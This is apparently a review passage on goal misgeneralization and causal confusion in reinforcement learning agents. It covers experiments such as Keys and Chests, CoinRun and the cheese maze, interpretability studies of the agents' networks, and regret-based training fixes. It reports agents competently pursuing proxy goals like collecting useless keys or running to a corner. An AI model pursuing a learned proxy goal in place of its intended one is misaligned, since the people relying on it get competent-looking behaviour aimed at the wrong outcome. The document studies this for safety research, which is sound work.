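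Zhao and colleagues tested the method in a simulated system of interacting objects and in a robot-arm task with magnets, with eight runs each. In one version of the object system with two corrupted variables, the method predicted the next state with 63.2% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for the best competing method and 48.3% for a version of it that did not verify arrows by intervention. The spread between runs was about 14 points, so the advantage over the competing method is uncertain. In the robot task, the method's average reward was 3.19, compared with 2.85 for the best alternative.

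The method needs a list of state variables and a way to set them. With "has key" and "position" as variables, it could in principle place an agent at the door without the key, but Zhao and colleagues use the locked door only as an illustration. They also acknowledge that some states may be unreachable and that interventions can require many resources. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (2022) describes an earlier method that was tested on a task with a key, in a gridworld whose designers deliberately correlated the key's position with the door. This method also received the positions and the state of the door as separate variables.

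Another kind of method infers a hidden variable from the agent's history. In CAE-PPO, also from da Costa Cunha and colleagues, a recurrent network estimates a hidden binary variable that determines the best behaviour for the whole episode. The policy and the value function both receive the estimate. CAE-PPO's average success rate across four small games was 98.7%, compared with 74.7% for ordinary PPO and 98.6% for a PPO agent whose value function received the true variable.

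In one of these games, the agent gets 12 hints that are each wrong 35% of the time. If the hints are independent, all 12 together identify the variable in only about 85% of episodes. The network reached 100%, so it must have used other information, probably the rewards in its input. The design assumes a single two-valued hidden variable that stays fixed throughout the episode, whereas possession of a key changes partway through.

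Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, require a simulator that can return to a saved state, much like the one Déletang and colleagues used to test agents. They run the simulation once with an action a and once with a reference action a₀, and train a model to predict the difference between the two outcomes:

Δz = z(a) − z(a₀)

Here z is the model's internal description of the future. Anything the action doesn't affect, such as the colour of the floor, is the same in both runs and cancels out.

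This reduced errors in the predicted physical effects of actions by 13.5% compared with a control model trained on the same data. On three robot benchmarks with altered physics, errors in predicted effects fell by about 20%. Training from scratch in this way made ordinary predictions less accurate, but adding this training later to an existing model did not. These results are for a predictive model, and an agent would still have to learn or plan with it.

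Some methods alter the training data without running the environment again. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) hides individual objects from a predictive model, which has to infer their movements from the other objects. This requires a pretrained network that divides images into objects. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) creates new combinations of objects from recorded experience. In its test, a robot trained on cubes arranged in a line had to lift one from a random arrangement. The robot had a high success rate with the added combinations, while the competing methods did poorly.

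To learn that the result depends on the key, a Key2Door agent would need simulations of the same action from the same position both with and without the key. Rerunning the simulation from the door with different actions would show what each action does there, but if every saved state includes the key, position would still predict the result perfectly.

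## Keys pursued as a goal, and how networks encode them

In Key2Door, an agent fails by ignoring a key it needs, but an agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep collecting keys it no longer needs. In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a game called Keys and Chests to demonstrate this. The agent moves through a maze, picks up any key it walks over, and opens a chest by walking over it while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward. Training mazes contain few keys and many chests, while test mazes contain the reverse.

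Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect as many keys as possible, because in training it would run into chests anyway on its way to the next key. A commenter replied that this might depend on how much the agent could see. If it saw the whole maze, it could easily discover the rule of going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which also works when keys are plentiful. If it saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself, it would have to explore, and picking up every key it came across would be a good habit in training.

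### Collecting keys that open nothing

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) built the game by modifying Heist, a maze game from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. They trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The network had no memory and received only the current image.

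In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them could never open anything. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display, in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

The average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Some of that gap may be unrelated to surplus keys, because chests are rarer in the test levels and even an ideal agent would need longer to find them. The agent's route is therefore better evidence than its score. The strongest evidence in the route is the agent's walk to the icons in the inventory display, since going there doesn't help it open chests.

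In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with an agent that observes the whole 15 × 15 grid, which bears on the commenter's prediction. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained by PPO still generalized badly to key-rich levels unless about 10% of the training levels were key-rich. They did well on ordinary levels and collected many keys on key-rich ones, so they could still navigate. Observing the whole grid gives an agent the information it needs to learn the right rule, but evidently doesn't ensure that it will.

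This is a case of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal other than the one rewarded in training. The key-rich levels are distinguishing levels, because collecting keys and opening chests earn different rewards there. A small number of them has little effect on training. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so if 1% of levels are key-rich, even a policy that earned nothing at all in them would lose only 1% of the available reward. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly study a training method that searches for such levels and shows them to the agent more often.)

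### A cause with a limit

The key is a causal feature, unlike the floor in the grass-sand maze. Removing a key from a training level of Keys and Chests means the agent can open one fewer chest.

That effect has a limit, however. With K keys and C chests in a level, the largest number of chests an agent can open is

R_max = min(K, C)

Each key opens one chest, so an agent can use every key when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but only three of them when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

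An agent that is after chests should therefore fetch another key only if

keys held < chests still closed

After opening n chests, the agent holds at most K − n keys, and C − n chests are still closed. In a training level, that is at most 3 − n keys for 10 − n chests, so the condition is true throughout every possible episode. A rule with the condition and a rule without it therefore always give the same result for whether another key is useful. More exploration would not change this, because no sequence of moves can produce a surplus of keys. In Key2Door, by contrast, the agent could always have walked to the door without the key. With the chests, the designer has to add levels, as with the lamp wired to the lock.

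The DeepMind agent trained only with closed doors made the same kind of mistake when it fetched a key even though the door was open. It too had not learned when a key is useful.

The inventory icons only look like keys. Walking toward an icon never yields a key, so it is a spurious feature in the strict sense. The agent probably saw few icons in training, because chests were so common that a key seldom stayed in the inventory for long.

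*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another item that is useful only for a while. In a gridworld that it sees in full, an agent collects apples, tries to avoid monsters, and can pick up shields. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear, so shields lose their value once the monsters are gone. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step one, because its episodes were long enough to include stretches without monsters.

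### Valuing keys, or never having learned to stop

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because key pickups are more frequent than rewards and correlate with them. Learning is generally easier when useful events come often.

The frequency of key pickups probably explains only a little of the agent's attraction to keys. The agent needs a key to open a chest, so pickups are at least as common as openings. The difference matters mainly early in training, when the agent may pick up a key and then fail to find a chest. Once the agent is competent, it uses nearly every key in a training level, and the two counts become almost equal. The agent also receives no reward for a pickup, so keys can become attractive only because the value function learns that a chest usually follows. An agent with the correct rule would learn that too. The frequency of pickups may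 therefore explain why keys become attractive early, but it doesn't explain why they remain attractive when there are no chests left to open.

A more direct explanation is that the agent never needed a rule for when to stop collecting, so it never learned one. The shield experiment fits this explanation, since training in situations where shields had become useless helped there. Nothing else in training teaches the agent to stop, either. Koch and colleagues point out that collecting surplus keys reduces the discounted return by delaying the next chest, but their discount factor is 0.999. A detour of 50 steps would reduce the discounted value of one chest's reward by only 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%, and there are no surplus keys in training to cause such a detour.

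*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an online forum post presenting the experiments, describes the agent as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader, adamShimi, asked whether the agent might instead be following a plan to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. In a training level, this plan would open as many chests as any other, only somewhat later.

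If the agent pursues keys for their own sake, it has no particular reason to look for the remaining chests after picking up the last key, whereas if it merely does things in a wasteful order, it should go and open them. Chasing the icons is consistent with both explanations, because an agent that wants all the keys before it turns to the chests would also keep chasing the icons for as long as it mistakes them for keys.

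Barnett had suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, to measure how closely the agent resembles a pure key collector. A simpler test would place an agent that already holds a key midway between the one remaining chest and a second key. An experimenter could then vary the number of keys the agent holds to see whether this affects its choice.

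Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They do not assume that the network represents the goal, and finding out whether it does requires examining its activations.

### Inside a network trained on Heist

The unmodified Heist game has up to three coloured keys, and each opens a matching lock on the way to a gem. The agent needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red. Researchers trained a small convolutional network with PPO for about 800 million steps, until it had mastered this game.

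They then placed the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with the three keys and the gem each in its own arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93% of trials it fetched the blue key first. This resembles the behaviour in Keys and Chests, because the agent pursued a key that had always been useful in training but had no use here.

To find out how the network encodes different objects, the researchers recorded its activations as the agent walked through a T-shaped maze. At every step they swapped the object at the end of the arm, showing the network each key and the gem in turn with everything else unchanged. Each channel in a convolutional layer produces a map of activations over the image. The same channels responded to all four objects, and their average activations rose and fell almost in parallel during the walk (the correlations averaged 0.956 in one layer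 and 0.931 in the next). The activations were stronger for some objects than for others.

To test whether these activations guide the agent, the researchers added the same constant to every activation in a layer while the agent was in the cross-shaped maze. In the fourth convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first in 94% of trials, while subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key in 52%. In the second layer, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key in 75%. The agent could still find its way through the maze.

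The researchers attribute this effect to activations that track which parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. These activations are strongly negative over those parts and fade toward zero as the agent collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive constant would therefore make an early moment resemble a later one, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This explains the result for the green key but not for the red one, which comes last and so should require a larger positive constant. In the fourth layer it required a negative constant instead, and the researchers have no firm explanation.

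Their more convincing intervention sets activations to zero in chosen regions of the maze. Zero is a normal value for these activations, whereas their other edits often needed values far outside the usual range. The walls did not change, but the agent avoided the zeroed regions and went to the object in the remaining arm every time. It still avoided them after the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms. The policy therefore uses this signal to decide where to go, and the signal marks a place as worth visiting whatever object is there. An experimenter who had only decoded "blue key" from the same layer might have concluded that the agent had a more specific goal.

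A linear probe on the network's third convolutional layer identified the agent's next target with 99.3% accuracy. But the agent collects the keys in a fixed order, so a probe can infer the next target by detecting which keys are still on the screen. In the last fully connected layer, probes for the target and for the direction of movement did no better than chance, even though the agent moved competently. The network presumably still encoded the direction in a form that the probe could not decode.

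These results come from one small architecture, mostly at a single point in training. An earlier study of a simpler maze game with one target found channels devoted to that target, so the encoding may well depend on how many objects the agent deals with.

### Looking back at a key or a ball

In Heist, the agent can see which keys remain, but the network studied in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) has to make a choice based on an object it can no longer see. In that paper's task, the agent starts next to a key or a ball and walks down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for going to the object that matches the one at the start.

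MemoryDT is a decision transformer, trained to predict the next action in another agent's recorded runs. Its input includes a target return, so it can imitate good runs or bad ones. The input also covers the last few steps, so at the junction the network can still use the first observation, which shows the starting object, even though the object is no longer in view.

The agent cannot use its position as a record of the object it saw in this task, because it takes the same four steps to the junction whichever object that was. Agents in the Frozen T-Maze, by contrast, chose different lanes. The arrangement at the junction varies independently of the starting object. All four combinations occur in training, and changing either one changes the correct turn.

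The network learns a separate vector of 256 numbers for each kind of object at each position, and it represents an observation as the sum of the vectors for everything in view. Before training, the vectors for a key at two different positions have nothing in common. Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis to the vectors for keys and balls at the positions where the starting object can appear, to find the directions in which these vectors differ most. The first direction separated keys from balls at every position, so training had apparently produced a shared code for "the starting object was a key".

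To test whether the policy uses that code, they added decoys to the first observation. If the real object was a key, they added two balls at other positions where the agent might see the starting object later in a run. The network had never seen such an observation. Let LD be the difference between its scores for turning left and turning right at the junction. The measure of success was

(LD with decoys − LD original) / (LD with object swapped − LD original)

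The score is 0 if the decoys have no effect and 1 if they work as well as replacing the key with a ball. Pairs of decoys usually scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Scores for single decoys were less predictable. In one setting, the same decoy scored 0.43 at one position and 0.03 at another.

Decoys might disturb the network in other ways, so Bloom and Bailey also tried changing only the first observation's component along the key-or-ball direction. The agent's preference for left or right changed much as it had with the decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys worked through this direction. But with one arrangement of objects at the junction and a high target return, reversing the direction did not reverse the turn. The policy therefore uses the variable in most situations but hasn't learned the matching rule perfectly.

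The experiment shows that a network can cleanly encode a key it saw earlier and act on it when nothing else in training could substitute for the key. MemoryDT was not trained on data in which something else always accompanied the key, which is the more worrying case.

### Decoding a state and using it

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured reward, decodability and use separately in the same agents.

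Each of Allchin's tasks contains a hidden state machine that moves from state to state as symbols arrive. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability ½, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state, and it earns 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the number of 1s has to be even at the end. An agent that has kept count can always get this right if it chooses the last symbol, and has a 50% chance if it doesn't, so the best possible success rate is

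½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%

An agent that has lost count succeeds half the time, which earns 67% of the best possible score. An agent trained with A2C, a weak method, reached 66%, and probes on its network could not decode the parity. Training with PPO raised the score to about 80%, and probes could then decode the parity somewhat accurately.

Remembering a key pickup is easier than tracking parity. The agent has a key afterwards whether or not it had one before, so the pickup merges two possible pasts into one state. In parity, no symbol merges states, and a single random symbol later makes even and odd endings equally likely, so the reward doesn't show the effect of an early action. Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 new state machines and counted a failure when the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 machines in which no symbol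 merges states, and on 20 of the other 50. All the networks were capable of representing the state. PPO solved a task in which the agent obtains a credential and submits it much later, which is the closest equivalent to carrying a key to a door.

Agents rarely earned high reward without a decodable state. Among the 106 failures, only two agents earned at least 85% of the best possible score. But these tasks have no built-in cue that could stand in for the state, as position does in Key2Door, so this is weak evidence about agents that have a shortcut.

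Low reward had different causes in different tasks. In one task, the agent earned only 41% of the best possible score, even though the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than guessing. In a task based on the check digit in product barcodes, the agent earned about 18% and the probe was only 3 points better than guessing. The barcode agent lacked a state that the probe could read, while the first agent had one and still chose badly. Better memory training might help the barcode agent but would do less for the first.

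An agent may not use a state that a probe can read from its activations. In a similar task, Allchin trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds, then edited each one's activations along the direction the probe had found. If the policy used that direction, the agent's preferred action should have changed to the one appropriate for the new state. In three networks, it changed this way more often than after a random edit of the same size, in up to 47% of cases. In the other two, the edit worked no better than a random one. Those two networks may have used the same information in another form, or not used it at all.

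The edits worked more reliably in seven policies that Allchin had also trained to predict the hidden state, producing the expected action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits.

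## Reaching a place instead of a coin or cheese

The agent in Keys and Chests kept collecting objects after they had stopped being useful. An agent can also learn to go to the place where the reward used to be. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this in two other Procgen games. (Their paper is an expanded version of the one that introduced the Keys and Chests agent.)

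### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. As with the lamp and the lock, the designer created this correlation, and the agent could not break it by exploring.

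Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The success rate alone would hide much of this failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that randomly moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so more than half of the coins lie roughly on the way to the right wall. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right wall with the coin in view behind it.

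A cleaner control makes the coin invisible and changes nothing else. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. That replication used 10 random seeds, a different training algorithm (V-MPO) and a network with memory, so the failure is not limited to PPO. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that completely ignored it would, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

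### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that falls into a pit also misses the coin, but that is a failure of skill. Under the definition that Langosco and colleagues give, goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is still goal-directed. To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed, they ask which of two kinds of model better predicts the agent's path τ:

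p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

The "agent" model assumes that the path comes from something pursuing a reward function R, and averages over many candidates for R. The "device" model assumes a fixed rule d that maps each observation to an action, and averages over many such rules. The weights η are the plausibility assigned to each candidate before anyone has seen the path. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

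The experiment used a 20 × 20 gridworld. The candidate goals were the squares an agent could reach, and a device could see only what kind of cell was directly in front of it. Scripts that imitated four kinds of behaviour generated the paths. A smaller −log p means the model predicts the path better.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
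| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it happens upon a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

An agent that walks straight to the old location is as clearly goal-directed as one that finds the new location, and only its low reward shows that it has the wrong goal. A wandering path doesn't fit any goal well, so the test correctly treats it as a failure of skill.

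Because the paths were scripted, this experiment shows that the measure works in a simple case but provides no evidence about trained networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the candidate goals are hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they rely on watching what the agent does.

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. "Capable" provisionally means that a little further tuning would be enough for the agent to do the task well. Suppose an agent runs past the coin because its network cannot detect coins in the middle of a level. Its behaviour would still be goal-directed and earn low reward, but under the stricter definition it might lack a capability rather than have the wrong goal. It is hard to tell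 which from behaviour alone, so it helps to look inside the network.

### The policy and the value function disagree

PPO trains a policy (the "actor") together with a value function (the "critic"). In the CoinRun agent, the two share the convolutional layers that process the image but have separate layers after that. Langosco and colleagues tested what each had learned.

Across 950 images from different stages of levels, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the value function's predictions at any stage. Predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, even without a coin there. This is an error, because an agent at the end of a level with no coin in it will earn nothing.

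To find out what the policy had learned, the researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could walk through. If the policy were trying to reach the place the value function rated most highly, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the predicted value peaked just before the agent passed through the wall.

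So the value function had learned to associate reward with the wall, while the policy had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues attribute this difference to the different inductive biases of the two parts. A more specific reason may be that the two parts do different jobs in training. The policy only has to choose an action, and moving right is nearly always a good choice, whatever is on the screen. The value function has to distinguish early parts of the level, where many dangers lie ahead, from late ones, and the wall is a reliable sign that the dangers are over. Training included no experience beyond the wall, because every successful episode ended at the coin.

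An analyst therefore can't infer what a policy pursues from the states its value function rates highly. The policy could also have the wrong goal even if the value function were entirely correct.

### How much variety is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

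Those levels give the agent only a tiny incentive to pursue the coin. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up by accident about 55% of the time, as the simple program did. With randomly placed coins in 2% of levels, it loses only about 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the available reward. Apparently that was enough for training to change the policy. But the share of counterexamples needed varies a lot between tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with the search tool, 20% was too few.

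*Goal Misgeneralization* found in its replication that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also did well when the coin could be anywhere.

The same kind of variety helped much less in a maze game, also from Procgen, in which the agent is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training. When they then placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a square region at the top right, and varied the size of that region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer predicted reward perfectly.

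The shape of the levels probably explains much of the difference. A CoinRun level is essentially a corridor, so an agent that moves right and takes the coin when it gets close will succeed in training and with the coin almost anywhere else. In a maze, the corresponding rule is to head for the top right and then look for the cheese. This works in training, where the cheese is always near that corner, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the agent may take a wrong turn early and never come near it. Varying the cheese's position within a small region therefore teaches the agent to recognize cheese but not to look for it outside that region.

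Armstrong and colleagues tried another way to resolve the ambiguity besides adding levels. They let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins but gave it no reward there. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right end. A person could then look at an example image for each and choose. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent trained on the average of the two functions, which needs no human choice, got it in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary and the paper does not explain how it finds the candidates, so it's hard to judge whether it would work on less obvious ambiguities.

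### A network that detects the cheese and still goes to the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents in detail. The agent's network has 3.5 million parameters and receives only an image of the maze. In its training mazes, the cheese was always within the top right 5 × 5 squares.

They first measured how often the agent went for the cheese when it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Every maze in this game has exactly one shortest path between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner either separate at a particular square or one route is part of the other. They kept 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes separate and the cheese is outside the 5 × 5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, and in some mazes it went to neither place.

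Its choice was partly predictable. A logistic regression using three distances was right in 82.4% of cases, whereas always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4%. The distances were

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner,
- the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and
- the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese affected whether the agent pursued it, even after accounting for the number of steps. That is odd for an agent trying to save time, since cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

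They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. They inspected the channels and found 11 with positive activations at the location of the cheese, wherever they put it.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the agent's most likely action at the decision point changed in 11% of 200 mazes. When it was in a different place, the action changed in 40%. So the channels influence the policy mostly through the location of the cheese, although the 11% indicates that they also carry some other information. The 40% is harder to judge because the action should stay the same if both cheese locations lie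 in the same direction, or if the agent would have gone to the corner anyway.

Mini and colleagues set just one of the network's 32,768 activations at this layer, in a channel that tracks the cheese, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target, and the edit failed for some of them.

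They measured this control by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At a probability of 0.695 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path exactly only 0.695¹⁰ ≈ 2.6% of the time, though it might still reach the target by a less direct path. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also process the cheese's location in ways that the 11 channels don't capture.

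Another set of experiments used differences between activations. Let h be the activations at this layer. Mini and colleagues computed them once with cheese in the maze and once without, and added a multiple c of the difference as the agent moved:

h′ = h + c · (h_cheese − h_no cheese)

Subtracting the cheese vector (c = −1) made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were none. Adding the vector (c = +1) did not make the agent more likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting that vector did not make it less likely.

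The asymmetry for the cheese suggests that this layer mainly represents where the cheese is, and later parts of the network determine whether the agent goes there. If the layer represented how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese, adding the vector should have increased the attraction. But Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, and their experiments don't clearly distinguish between the two interpretations.

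*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a smaller project on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction in which to move. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top right 5 × 5 region, but often lead to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. Since channels halfway through the network track the cheese, this suggests that the agent's mistake arises in the second half.

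So this agent goes to the corner because its training never required it to let the cheese override the corner when the two are far apart, not because its network can't detect cheese in unfamiliar places. In the Heist agent's network, by contrast, the same channels responded to every key and the gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the study of that agent, set out to extend the work of Mini and colleagues to several targets. The results differed, which is a reason not to generalize from either network.

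### Why rare levels have little influence

The obvious remedy is to train on more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. These are distinguishing levels, like the key-rich levels in Keys and Chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when such levels are rare in training, and how a training method can find them even if the designer doesn't already suspect that the agent is heading for the corner.

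In the formal definition, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. The worrying case is a small fraction α of C-distinguishing levels in training and a large fraction β after deployment.

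If returns lie between 0 and 1, the earlier argument about key-rich levels applies, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses at most α on average in training. Real training never finds an exactly optimal policy. If it stops within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this policy. After deployment, the policy's average loss can exceed βC. For example, with α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the agent would be at most one percentage point below the optimum in training and more than 50 points below it afterwards.

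This theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce such a policy. An agent might learn to go to the cheese even if α is zero, because of its biases. The CoinRun agents, for example, responded to an incentive of less than one percent.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A policy that ignores the cheese loses little on average, but it loses a lot in particular levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure this with regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and the return of the policy π:

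G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

They propose training the policy to minimize its worst-case regret. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and the policy trains on those. If the policy always goes to the corner, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese somewhere else, even if no one has identified the corner as a proxy.

In theory, this removes the problem. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on average after deployment, however common distinguishing levels become. The converse also holds, because a policy within ε of optimal for every mix of levels has worst-case regret of at most ε.

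The guarantee becomes weaker if the agent can't see everything. Suppose a treasure is behind one of two closed doors, and the agent can open only one. No policy is optimal in both versions of this level, so some regret always remains. An adversary may keep choosing such levels, and training then does little to reduce smaller regrets on other levels.

It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing the agent's return. An adversary that minimizes return can choose mazes where walls completely enclose the cheese, and the agent can learn nothing from these. Such a maze has zero regret, because no policy could do better. In a separate experiment, agents trained against a return-minimizing adversary did not become competent in any kind of level.

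The practical methods approximate the adversary with a store of 4,096 levels. Robust prioritized level replay works as follows:

1. It generates new levels from the training distribution, runs the current policy on them and estimates its regret, without updating the policy.
2. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in the store.
3. At other times, it draws levels from the store, trains the policy on them with PPO and updates their regret estimates.

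A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding or removing walls, and stores the changed levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could not move the cheese out of the corner, but they could turn one useful level into many similar ones.

The store matters because ordinary training uses each level only once. The training settings imply that a run on the simpler mazes has about 6,100 batches of 256 levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the agent will encounter only about 16 of them in the entire run. With a store, the agent can train on the same distinguishing level repeatedly for as long as the policy does badly on it.

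### Results in three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three gridworlds based on games Langosco's group used. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching either object ends the episode. To encourage agents to rely on the dish, they included the dish's position six times in the observation and the cheese's once. The third gridworld is their version of Keys and Chests.

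They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed before agents generalized well, and how the regret-based methods compared.

| Gridworld | Proxy | Share ordinary training needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The corner | About 10% | All did well at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | The dish | About 1% | Did well at lower shares |
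| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys | About 10% | Did well at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training |

Agents that did poorly on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones and scored highly on the proxy. Below the thresholds, then, ordinary training produced agents that played competently but pursued the wrong goal.

The 10% in Cheese in the Corner is much more than the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun, even though an agent presumably loses more reward per distinguishing level by ignoring the cheese than by ignoring the coin. The size of the incentive therefore doesn't predict how many counterexamples an agent needs. How easily the network can learn the alternative rule probably matters too, since in CoinRun the agent only has to add a small detour to what it already does.

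The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each level. It did well in all three gridworlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely or change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

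### Where the adversary fails

Designers of more complicated tasks usually can't calculate the best possible return. The practical estimate of regret is

(highest return so far in this level) − (average return of the current policy)

This works reasonably well with a single piece of cheese. If the agent finds it once by luck but usually misses it, the two numbers are far apart and the level stays in the store.

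In Keys and Chests, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one chest in every attempt. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. But its highest return so far is also 1, so the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary discards the kind of level the agent needs to train on. The agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance in these levels because chests are scarce. With estimated regret, the adversary no longer raised the share of key-rich levels, and ACCEL's ability to multiply the levels in its store seems to have made the problem worse.

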